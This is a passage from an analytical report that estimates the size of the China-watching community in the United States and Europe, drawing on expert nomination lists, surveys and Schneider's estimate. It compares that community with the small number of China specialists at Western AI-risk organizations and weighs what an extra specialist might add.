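Keller and colleagues counted as a China expert anyone whom other experts named. This avoids an arbitrary rule about who qualifies, but it means that the list measures recognition by peers. Someone who works full-time on China can be missing from it because colleagues don't think of them as a fellow expert.

In 2019, 100 people signed a fairly conciliatory open letter on China in the *Washington Post*, and about 140 signed a tougher one in the *Journal of Political Risk*. The expert list includes 43 signers of the first letter but only nine of the second.

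Most of the missing signers were not China specialists by any definition. The first letter's signers included Joseph Nye, a scholar of international relations, and one signer of the second letter was a self-described painter. But the nine hawks who did make the list were nominated mainly by people outside the United States. Of the sixteen people who nominated at least one of them, only four were US-based, and one of those four was also a hawk. Keller and colleagues suspect that supporters of engagement with China have lost influence over American policy but can still police "the boundaries of the China-expert community".

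The hawks may not object to where the boundary falls. Only one of the nine identified as an expert on contemporary Chinese politics. Another wrote that international relations was the right label, and the rest didn't complete the survey.

Technology analysts could be missing for a similar reason. The invitation page, *China Elites Expert Survey*, describes the aim as a complete list of experts on "contemporary Chinese politics", and the survey included questions about whether respondents were experts on that subject or on political elites. A political scientist answering those questions is likely to think of people who study the Communist Party's leadership, its local officials or its foreign policy. Jeffrey Ding, a professor who has written about Chinese AI, could well come to mind, but an analyst who tracks Chinese chip factories or safety tests for AI models seems much less likely to.

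This is an inference from the wording. Keller and colleagues don't say how many technology analysts they found, and outsiders can't easily check, because the team altered parts of the published data to prevent anyone from identifying individual experts. Readers therefore can't look up Matt Sheehan or Scott Singer, for example.

The list also doesn't show how many people read Chinese, because the questions that the team describes don't cover language. Among the experts whose education the team could trace, 20% to 30% of most age groups had a degree from a university in mainland China. That leaves out people who learned Chinese in Taiwan, at home or at a Western university.

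### Thousands in the United States

*The Changing U.S. China Watching Community and the Demise of Engagement* (McCourt, 2022) gives a much larger figure for the United States alone than the 662 people in the table. McCourt, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, interviewed 121 US-based China experts between late 2017 and September 2021. One of them, a senior journalist, remembered an annual dinner in the 1980s for journalists, diplomats and think-tank analysts who worked on China. According to this account, such a dinner would be impossible now because the community has grown to "multiple thousands".

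The figure is therefore an impression, even though Keller and colleagues cite McCourt's later book for it. The people McCourt interviewed gave different dates for when the growth took off, but most said it was within the previous fifteen to twenty years.

Other evidence also shows that the community has grown. In the early 1980s, the only institutions in Washington with serious capacity to study China were the Brookings Institution and a graduate school at Johns Hopkins University. A former diplomat told McCourt that the American mission in Beijing had 25 staff in the late 1970s, about 100 a few years later and well over 1,000 under President George W. Bush. However, even at that size, its political section had just over 30 officers, and its economic section had about as many. Those two sections presumably did most of the mission's analysis, so counting all its staff as China watchers would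 exaggerate their number more than tenfold.

The community's boundaries are just as unclear in Washington. One analyst told McCourt that even zoologists who want to protect pandas are China watchers, and that for economic questions the community includes the Federal Reserve, Wall Street and the international departments of large companies. Under definitions this broad, a total in the thousands is plausible, but many of those people would not call China their main subject.

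In The China Project's interview transcript *The sociology of 'China-watching,' beyond the dove/hawk divide*, McCourt describes the community as concentric circles and prefers not to draw a boundary around it. Perhaps dozens of people are at the center, mostly at major Washington think tanks and often with government experience. He places his own university's East Asia scholars somewhere near the edge, and thinks a colleague who studied regional tea culture would probably fall outside the community.

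Estimates of dozens, several hundred and several thousand China watchers in the United States can all be right if the first covers people everyone in the field would recognize, the second covers people at least one other expert would name, and the third covers everyone whose job regularly involves China. None of these circles is limited to people who spend most of their working time on the country.

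### The estimate of 700

In 2022, Jordan Schneider and Pradyumna Prasad tried to count the people who research China outside the US government. The count appeared in an Effective Altruism Forum post arguing that donors should fund more research on China. It is essentially Schneider's, since Prasad mainly helped estimate the costs of a war between the United States and China. Schneider runs ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, and had interviewed more than 250 journalists, academics and policymakers who focus on China.

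The post gives a total of about 700 people and warns that some of its numbers could be "2x off". If the total is off by that much, the true number could be anywhere from 350 to 1,400. The groups the post describes also don't add up to 700.

| Group | People |
|---|---:|
| Senior fellows at the most influential Washington think tanks | 15 |
| Research assistants at those think tanks | 24 |
| Federally funded research centers, such as RAND | 50 |
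| American military universities | 100 |
| Academics whose work touches on China policy | 250 |
| **Sum of the groups** | **439** |
| **Stated total** | **about 700** |
| **Difference** | **about 261** |

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the 700 includes people outside the United States. The post's summary describes them as people "in the United States", but the main text reaches the number while estimating "other global academics outside the PRC" whose research influences thinking in Washington. If the missing 261 people are academics in places such as Britain, Japan and Australia, the figures add up to 700 and the summary is wrong.

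The 700 is almost certainly meant as the grand total, because the post multiplies it by an average salary of $100,000 to get $70 million a year for all research on China. The sentence could also mean that there are 700 such academics abroad in addition to the 439 people in the United States, which would bring the total to about 1,140.

The number also changes within the post. The summary gives 700, then refers to the same researchers as "the 600" in the next sentence. According to a footnote, including scholars of international relations and historians of foreign policy might double the number to 1,200, which also implies 600. These look like leftovers from an earlier draft. The discrepancy matters little given the stated margin of error, but 700 as a count of Americans is the least reliable version of the estimate.

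Some of the estimates for individual groups are also uncertain. An earlier paragraph of the post gives about two dozen people at American staff colleges, while the table lists 100 at military universities. The categories may not be identical, but using 24 instead of 100 would lower the total from 439 to 363.

Academics are the largest group, at 250, and Schneider estimated their number indirectly. The National Committee on United States–China Relations, a nonprofit that organizes exchanges and dialogues, runs a program that trains academics who work on China to make their research useful to policymakers. The program had taken about 20 people every two years for 15 years, or roughly 150 in total. Schneider uses that as a baseline but doesn't explain the additional 100. Presumably he assumed that many academics with similar interests never took part.

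Another hundred or so Americans work on China for political risk firms, corporate lobbying offices and industry groups. Schneider leaves them out of the total because their work mostly serves their employers. They would raise the American total to about 540.

Schneider's estimate of 700 is close to the 662 Americans on the expert list, but the two figures cover different groups. Schneider includes research on anything related to China, whereas Keller and colleagues asked about politics, and their list also includes journalists. If two-thirds of the 662 are academics, as in the list as a whole, that makes about 440, far more than Schneider's 250. The share is probably even higher in the United States, where academics dominate the most-nominated names.

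The think-tank figures are closer. Applying the list's 12.9% to the 662 gives about 85 people, compared with 89 in Schneider's first three groups. This gives some support to the idea that around a hundred think-tank researchers in the United States were recognized by others as China experts, at least in the early 2020s.

### How few people cover each subject

Schneider's counts by specialty are perhaps more useful than the total of a few hundred, because they show how few people work on each subject. The counts seem to refer mainly to the 250 academics, and every figure is approximate.

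| Specialty | People |
|---|---:|
| China's armed forces | 20 |
| Decision-making among the Communist Party's leaders | 12 |
| Space | 5 |
| Semiconductor policy | 5 |
| Nuclear policy | 5 |
| Biotechnology | 3 |
| Geoengineering | 1, working half time on it |

The list comes to about 50 people, or a fifth of the academics. The total may be slightly lower, because the five who study nuclear policy could be among the 20 who study the armed forces. None of the three who study biotechnology approached it as a source of catastrophic risk.

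There is no figure for AI. The post suggests that donors fund a review of how many analysts cover China for each major risk, and under AI safety it mentions technology policy and semiconductor analysts. It also suggests a general survey, whose questions would include how many analysts work on China at all. Schneider thought that a very thorough version would cost about $1 million, but that one person could learn a good deal about part of the problem in six months.

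The post does describe the language ability of one group, the two dozen research assistants, who are in their twenties and have "at least passable Mandarin". Passable Mandarin might not meet the standard used above for reading policy documents. The post also estimates that think tanks and similar employers had only about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26 who wanted to work on China. Many people who could read Chinese well therefore had little chance of a job that used it, and a count of China watchers misses them.

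### A survey of programs instead of people

The National Committee also surveyed American programs that study China's foreign relations and security. *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (Berris, Costigan and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. In December 2020 the committee sent 33 questions to 125 institutions, and 82 (66%) answered. Of those, 39 were at universities, 27 were think tanks, 13 were other nonprofits and three were something else.

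The committee included only organizations with a "critical mass" of relevant specialists or activities, leaving out those that had only one or two researchers on these subjects or worked on them only occasionally. This rule suits a study of institutions but undercounts people, because it drops every lone specialist at a small college or a think tank focused on other subjects. It would probably exclude most AI-risk organizations today. Even IAPS has only two staff whose biographies show a main focus on China.

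The published report contains no headcount. The questionnaire covered staff and budgets, but the report's only staffing result is whether staff numbers had changed over the previous three to five years for reasons other than the pandemic.

| Change in staff | Programs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Significantly increased | 12 | 15% |
| Moderately increased | 27 | 33% |
| Stayed the same | 32 | 39% |
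| Moderately decreased | 6 | 7% |
| Significantly decreased | 5 | 6% |

More than three times as many programs had grown as had shrunk. Budgets followed a similar pattern, with 41 up and 12 down. The answers don't show how many people this growth involved, since a program that went from three researchers to five and one that went from 30 to 50 could both report a significant increase. The report is a shortened and anonymized version of an internal document, so the committee may have unpublished staff numbers.

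The inclusion rule allows a rough check on Schneider's estimate. If each of the 125 institutions had at least three relevant researchers, the total would be at least 375. A total of 700 would mean an average of 5.6 per institution, which is believable for a mix of large and small centers. But 375 isn't a firm minimum, because an organization could also qualify through its events and exchanges, and one professor may belong to two centers.

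The 82 answers also come from fewer than 82 institutions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, appears four times under four different programs, and Stanford University and the University of California San Diego appear three times each. Adding up the staff of all these programs would count shared researchers twice, as adding up the affiliate lists of AI-risk organizations does.

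The survey is more informative about the quality of the community than its size. Respondents complained about a surge of self-described China experts, many of whom were interested mainly in American policy toward China and had never studied the country. One reviewer wrote, "Everyone is a China expert these days. Or wants to be." Other newcomers had brought useful knowledge of security or technology. A count by job title would include both groups, but a count by nomination would probably leave out many of them.

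Respondents also named AI, Chinese science and technology policy, and technology standards among the field's main research gaps, even though the 82 programs included CSET and DigiChina, which both specialize in such subjects. This also suggests that only a small part of the China-watching community worked on technology in 2020.

The survey is six years old, and its answers on staffing describe the late 2010s. At least one of the 82 programs, MacroPolo, has since closed. A current estimate would need new staff figures from each program, because growth before 2020 doesn't show how budgets and American politics have affected the programs since.

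### European China watchers

The nomination list includes about 400 China experts in Europe, with the same definition and the same gaps as for the United States. A more recent count looks twice as large, but it probably counts appearances rather than people.

Women Insight on China, a Czech think tank's initiative, studied how often women speak at public events about China. Its *Where Are Europe's Women China Experts?* (2025) covers 252 events held in 21 countries between October 2024 and October 2025, with 63 host organizations and 876 panelists.

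The study doesn't specify whether someone who spoke at five events counts once or five times, but five times seems more likely. The 876 panelists spoke at 268 events or separate panels, an average of 3.3 per panel, which is about the usual size. Moderators are also counted once for each panel, since the numbers of men and women add up to 272, the number of moderated panels, even though one person moderated nine of them.

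The study's podcast figures show how much repeat appearances can inflate a count of people. European organizations produced 210 episodes about China in the same period, with 320 guests. The 20 most frequent guests made 90 appearances. If the 320 counts appearances rather than people, there were at most 250 different guests (320 − 90 + 20). If panelists reappeared at the same rate, the 876 would be at most about 685 people, and probably fewer, because the 250 doesn't account for repeat appearances by guests outside the top 20.

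Some of the speakers are not European China watchers. A panel on trade with China may include a politician, a business executive or an economist who mostly studies something else. Other speakers come from outside Europe, such as Victor Shih, a frequent podcast guest who teaches at the University of California San Diego. The count also misses some China watchers, because analysts in government and companies rarely speak in public, and Women Insight on China looked only at events and podcasts from think tanks and major university centers. Four hundred is still the better figure for Europe, as a minimum count of people whom other experts recognize.

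Staff numbers at the largest institutes would be a useful check, but overviews of the field tend to omit them. *Europe's Fragmented China Expertise* (Messingschlager 2025) describes the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin as Europe's largest think tank on contemporary China. It describes the SOAS China Institute in London, which published the article, as having Europe's largest community of China scholars. The article gives no headcount for either. MERICS hosted 32 of the 252 events, twice as many as any other organization, but that count reflects its interest in public events as much as its size.

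European expertise also seems to be more scattered than American expertise. A scholar at Copenhagen Business School told the research policy news outlet Science|Business that Europe had "very few China centres with a critical mass" compared with the United States. A European survey that used the National Committee's rule would therefore miss a larger share of experts. The European China Knowledge Network, which MERICS and its partners launched in 2025 to connect officials with experts across the EU, might be better able to count experts individually.

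## Comparing the two groups

Western AI-risk organizations have about one China-focused employee for every nine China experts at American and European think tanks. This is the best-supported ratio, though the true one is probably between 1 to 5 and 1 to 25. Published figures can also produce ratios of 1 to 7 or 1 to 44, because they cover different kinds of people.

### How the ratio depends on the figures

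The ratio of 80,000 Hours' figure of 100 people to Schneider's total of 700 China researchers is 1 to 7. Both numbers are weak, because the 100 is an upper limit and the groups counted in the 700 add up to only 439.

The ratio of 1:44 compares 50 people with 2,200. The 50 comes from applying the 5% share in 80,000 Hours' sample to a field of 1,000, and the 2,200 are the names on Keller and colleagues' list of experts on Chinese politics. Replacing 100 with 50 doubles the gap from 1:7 to 1:14, and then replacing 700 with 2,200 roughly triples it to 1:44.

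The staff lists, which neither ratio uses, suggest that Western AI-risk organizations have 8 to 21 China-focused employees. With 15 as the middle value, the ratio of these employees to the full list of 2,200 experts is 1 to 147. But this compares staff at Western organizations with experts worldwide, most of whom are professors.

### A fairer comparison

The estimate of 15 excludes Chinese organizations, so the comparison should also exclude the 442 experts in mainland China, who are probably the least complete part of the list. That leaves 1,758 experts, or a ratio of 1 to 117. Counting only experts in the United States and Europe, where most Western AI-risk organizations are, leaves 1,062, or a ratio of 1 to 71.

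The type of employer matters even more than the location. Two-thirds of the experts work at universities, but staff at AI-risk organizations mostly do the kind of work think tanks do. If think tanks employ the same share of experts in the United States and Europe as on the whole list (12.9%), they employ 137 people there, and the ratio is 1 to 9.

Keller and colleagues report place and employer separately, so the 137 is an estimate. Their public dataset could probably improve it.

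Adjusting for seniority moves the ratio the other way. The 15 includes junior staff, but the 137 probably undercounts them, because experts are more likely to name well-known people than research assistants. Keller and colleagues also found that think-tank jobs were slightly more common among experts over 50. Schneider counted about 24 research assistants and 15 senior fellows at Washington's most influential think tanks. If the list includes only senior people, and every think tank has that same mix of junior and senior staff, adding the junior staff raises the 137 to 356 and makes the ratio 1 to 24. This is an extreme case, since the list surely includes some junior analysts.

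The staff lists are mostly from 2026 and the 2,200 names are from March 2024, but matching the dates changes little. Using the August 2026 total of 2,500 would raise the number at American and European think tanks to 156, for a ratio of 1 to 10. Even 156 may be too high, because many of the experts added in the latest rounds came from South America, Africa and the Middle East.

| Comparison | AI-risk side | China-watching side | Ratio |
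|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80,000 Hours' upper limit and Schneider's total | 100 | 700 | 1 to 7 |
| 5% share and Schneider's total | 50 | 700 | 1 to 14 |
| 5% share and the full expert list | 50 | 2,200 | 1 to 44 |
| Staff lists and the full expert list | 15 | 2,200 | 1 to 147 |
| Without mainland China | 15 | 1,758 | 1 to 117 |
| United States and Europe only | 15 | 1,062 | 1 to 71 |
| **Think tanks in the United States and Europe** | **15** | **137** | **1 to 9** |
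| The same, with research assistants added | 15 | 356 | 1 to 24 |

The ratio of 1:9 is best for comparing people who do similar jobs in similar places. It becomes 1:17 if the AI-risk side has 8 people, 1:7 if it has 21, and 1:5 at the high estimate of 30. The ratio of 1:117 is better for comparing the AI-risk field with the whole China-watching community outside mainland China.

No similar ratio exists for people who read Chinese. AI-risk organizations may employ about 115 of them, but nobody has counted how many China watchers read Chinese.

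### Organizations with more than two specialists

Counting organizations instead of people makes the AI-risk field look even smaller. A survey by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2021) found 125 American institutions that met Berris and colleagues' threshold of more than one or two China researchers or a comparable level of activity. The committee called these institutions "leading", so it may have overlooked smaller ones.

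About two AI-risk organizations pass if we ignore the requirement to be American. IAPS has four employees who work on China at least some of the time. The Safe AI Forum has only two such employees in the staff-list count, but its activities probably qualify it. It runs dialogues between scientists and publishes a newsletter on Chinese safety research, regulation, diplomacy and export controls, according to its *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*.

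The number of AI-risk organizations with three China specialists depends on who counts as a specialist. None has three employees whose biographies clearly show a main focus on China. The total rises to four with a broader definition that includes affiliates, which adds the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and students with grants, which adds the Future of Life Institute. The staff lists also omit some people, so a large organization such as GovAI could have three specialists and still be missed.

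Most of the field's China specialists therefore seem to have few colleagues who can check their reading of a Chinese document or take over when they leave.

### People with ties to both groups

Some of the China experts that people in AI safety rely on most work outside AI-risk organizations. Jeffrey Ding is a professor at George Washington University, Helen Toner runs CSET, Matt Sheehan is at Carnegie, and Graham Webster edits DigiChina at Stanford.

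Toner has the closest ties to AI safety. In ChinaTalk's interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she said she has her feet "in two worlds", the AI safety community and CSET. She said most of the CSET team is not "AGI-pilled". The term describes people who are convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can, is a serious prospect in the near future. Toner also spent nine months in Beijing in 2018 studying Mandarin and China's AI industry.

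Ding, who sits on GovAI's board with Toner, writes ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing about AI. In the 2023 interview *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, Ding gave an example of what such work offers people worried about AI risk. Ding had looked at about 20 Chinese language models and found that about half of the publications describing them discussed ethics, governance or safety, though mostly bias and toxic content rather than AGI.

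Webster is further from the AI-risk field. Hendrix (2025) interviewed Webster in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, after a trip to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Webster was "quite agnostic" about whether existential risk from AI is a serious issue, but explained in detail how China regulates AI and how little its rules address such risks. People who worry about these risks can use that information regardless of Webster's own view.

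Where these four people are counted affects the ratio mainly by changing the size of the smaller group. The table shows the effect on the comparison with all experts in the United States and Europe, assuming all four are on the expert list. Outsiders can't check that assumption.

| Where the four people count | AI-risk side | China-watching side | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China watchers only | 15 | 1,062 | 1 to 71 |
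| AI-risk field only | 19 | 1,058 | 1 to 56 |
| Both | 19 | 1,062 | 1 to 56 |

Moving four people from the group of 1,062 to the group of 15 would make the smaller group more than a quarter larger and barely change the larger one. In the comparison with think tanks, only Toner and Sheehan would move, since Ding and Webster work at universities. The ratio would change from 1:9 to 1:8.

The base case classifies people by employer, so it counts Sheehan, Webster, Ding and Toner only as China watchers. Even under a looser rule, it would be hard to put them in both groups. Sheehan and Webster clearly focus on China but don't work for an AI-risk organization. Ding and Toner help govern one, but Ding also studies technology and the rise of great powers more generally, and Toner runs an organization that covers much more than China.

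### How many China watchers work on AI

Nobody seems to have counted the general China watchers who work on AI. Neither Keller and colleagues nor Schneider gives a figure.

Berris and colleagues' survey gives a rough idea of how unusual the subject was in 2020. Respondents could choose foreign policy, economics, the environment, domestic politics or the military as their program's focus, but not technology. Anyone who worked mainly on AI would have had to choose "Other". Respondents for 29 of the 82 programs did so, though not necessarily because they worked on AI. At least four of the 82 had a clear interest in technology: CSET, DigiChina, MacroPolo and a Council on Foreign Relations program on emerging technologies.

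The field has grown since then. Toner told ChinaTalk that RAND now has a large program on emerging technology and national security. When CSET started in 2019, people were surprised that anyone wanted a whole organization devoted to the topic.

The best-known sources of analysis are small, or don't publish the number of people involved:

- **ChinaTalk** lists five staff. ChinaTalk's biography of Irene Zhang says she writes about AI in China. The others' interests include semiconductors, supply chains and relations between China and Russia.
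- **ChinAI** is Ding's newsletter.
- **DigiChina** is a network of contributors from different institutions, and Webster gave no number for them. Its coverage extends well beyond catastrophic risk. For example, DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference asks whether humanoid robots should have ID cards.
- **CSET** had more than 30 analysts in 2022, according to Schneider, plus nine people working on data. Toner described "a whole range of China specialists" throughout the organization but didn't say how many.
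- **Asia Society** sent three contributors to the 2026 World AI Conference, though they may not work on AI full-time. Asia Society added a fourth view from Kristy Loke of MATS, so even a general China think tank drew on the AI safety field for this subject.

Including Sheehan and Singer at Carnegie, these sources name eight people outside AI-risk organizations who work on Chinese AI. CSET alone must employ several more, and other think tanks, universities and consultancies employ others. A total of 30 to 100 in the United States and Europe seems plausible, but that is a guess. If it is 50, about 5% of the China experts there work on AI, and they outnumber the China specialists at AI-risk organizations by about 3 to 1.

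### Why a small headcount might make an extra person matter more

80,000 Hours argues that, all else equal, another person working on coordination between China and the West should have a large impact because so few people do it. This argument relies on diminishing returns, where the first few people in a field can take the most valuable tasks and leave less valuable ones for those who join later.

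80,000 Hours doesn't give a formula, but a simple model shows how much the headcount matters. Suppose that doubling the number of people always adds the same amount of benefit. Then:

value of one more person ≈ *k* / *N*

Here *N* is the number of people already doing the work, and *k* measures how important the problem is and how much progress people can make on it. If *N* is 15 instead of 100, an extra person is worth almost seven times as much.

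A small *N* doesn't help if *k* is close to zero, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it could be. To have a large impact, a person would need to be in the right position at the right time and have good enough judgment to use that position well. AI would also have to matter as much as people fear, and the coordination problem would have to be solvable but not likely to resolve on its own. 80,000 Hours thinks these conditions are somewhat unlikely to all hold, so it expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. It recommends the path anyway because the impact could be very large if they did.

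An extra person can also do harm, for example by acting alone on something that more experienced people had good reasons to avoid. In a field of 15 people, one person's mistake can damage everyone's relationships with Chinese scientists and officials.

The field may also be small because there are few jobs. 80,000 Hours warns that it could be hard to find full-time work as a translator specializing in AI safety and governance. Schneider describes a similar shortage of jobs for young China analysts generally, and estimated in 2022 that $10 million over two years could double the number entering the field. If a lack of jobs is keeping the field small, funding another post would help more than finding another applicant.

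### Whether outside experts fill the gap

AI-risk organizations can learn from China experts they don't employ. They can read ChinAI for free, invite Sheehan to a meeting or commission a report from a consultant. Outside experts also correct mistakes that affect everyone. According to Schneider, senior US defense officials overstated China's AI spending in speeches by perhaps a hundredfold until CSET worked out a better figure.

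The model can include these people by giving each of them a weight, *w*, for how well their work substitutes for that of a China specialist at an AI-risk organization:

effective *N* = 15 + *w* × 50

The 50 is the guess above for the number of general China watchers who work on AI. If they are perfect substitutes for the specialists (*w* = 1), the effective number is 65, and an extra person is worth less than a quarter as much as if the China watchers were no help. If *w* is 0.1, the effective number is 20, and an extra person is worth three-quarters as much. The argument therefore depends more on how useful the China watchers' work is to the AI-risk field than on whether the field has 10 or 20 China specialists.

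Schneider wrote in a 2022 post that only a "vanishing percentage" of China researchers were trying to reduce catastrophic risks, and that almost all spending on China research was poorly suited to that goal. If "vanishing" means 1% of the 700, that is seven people. Even 5% would be 35, and that would cover all catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. The post was an appeal to donors and gives no count to support the phrase, but Schneider knew the field well.

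Other evidence supports this. In 2022 Schneider suggested paying for a study of how people in China discuss AI safety, and a year later Ding said the subject still needed more systematic research. When Toner spoke to ChinaTalk in 2025, CSET was only then hiring someone to work on the most advanced AI.

The gap has narrowed since then. Concordia AI and the Safe AI Forum both report regularly on Chinese AI safety. A Carnegie Endowment study (2025) describes the founding of China's AI safety association as a victory for Chinese policy experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. ChinaTalk has received grants from Anthropic and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, so some of its funding now comes from people who care about these risks.

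Analysts' work can also help prevent a catastrophe even if they don't worry about one. Someone who studies chip exports for commercial reasons may know better than any safety researcher how much computing power Chinese companies have. The weight of analysts' work is probably high on chips, companies and regulation, where many of them ask the same questions as the AI-risk field. It is probably much lower on questions such as which Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, or what safety tests a Chinese company would accept.

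### Whether people in China fill it

There are thousands of people at the Chinese institutions that 80,000 Hours recommends. Those who work on AI governance could easily outnumber all the China specialists at Western AI-risk organizations.

Most Chinese think tanks also have government ties, which give them more direct access to officials than many Western think tanks have. The Carnegie study argues that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty, and cites the founding of China's association as an example. Someone who wants Chinese companies to test their models more carefully might therefore achieve more by supporting researchers in Beijing than by adding an analyst in London.

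But these researchers can't replace a China specialist at a Western organization, who can judge what its Chinese counterparts mean and what they can't say. The researchers' main job is to advise Chinese institutions, and the same government ties can make it hard for them to criticize official policy or share what they know with foreigners. American respondents told Berris and colleagues that people in China had become reluctant to speak openly with them.

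The size of the Chinese institutions may even make an extra specialist elsewhere more useful. When more people write about AI governance in Chinese, the same 15 people have more documents to read and more possible partners to meet.

### What headcount leaves out

The model counts everyone as equally productive, which is wrong. Schneider says that Saif Khan, a former lawyer at CSET, took only two years to move beyond the existing research on American semiconductor policy. Schneider attributes this more to the time and support CSET gave its researchers than to unusual talent. An extra person at an organization with good data and contacts could achieve far more than the same person working alone.

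It is harder to know whether good research changes policy. Keller and colleagues cite a 2005 study that ranked experts as the second most influential group in American foreign policy. Schneider estimated an 80% to 90% chance that donors could influence global policy toward China by funding research, and a 20% to 40% chance that such research could influence the Chinese government enough to materially reduce catastrophic risk.

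Readers of Schneider's post were more doubtful. One thought it plausible that the typical think-tank publication had almost no effect on policy. A longtime CIA analyst of China, whose comments Schneider posted, gave much lower odds that donors could reduce the risk of war, arguing that ideology, self-interest and material conditions drive most policy. The analyst didn't think poor understanding of China contributed much to that risk, but still strongly supported more research because it costs little compared with military spending.

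People in AI safety often ask why the United States and China aren't discussing how to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Toner's answer was that the two sides don't agree on what the problem is. At a discussion at Chatham House, a British think tank, even the Chinese organizers disagreed about whether to focus on superintelligence or on AI development more broadly. More staff might not remove this obstacle, because a good China specialist could explain the disagreement to a Western audience but couldn't settle it.
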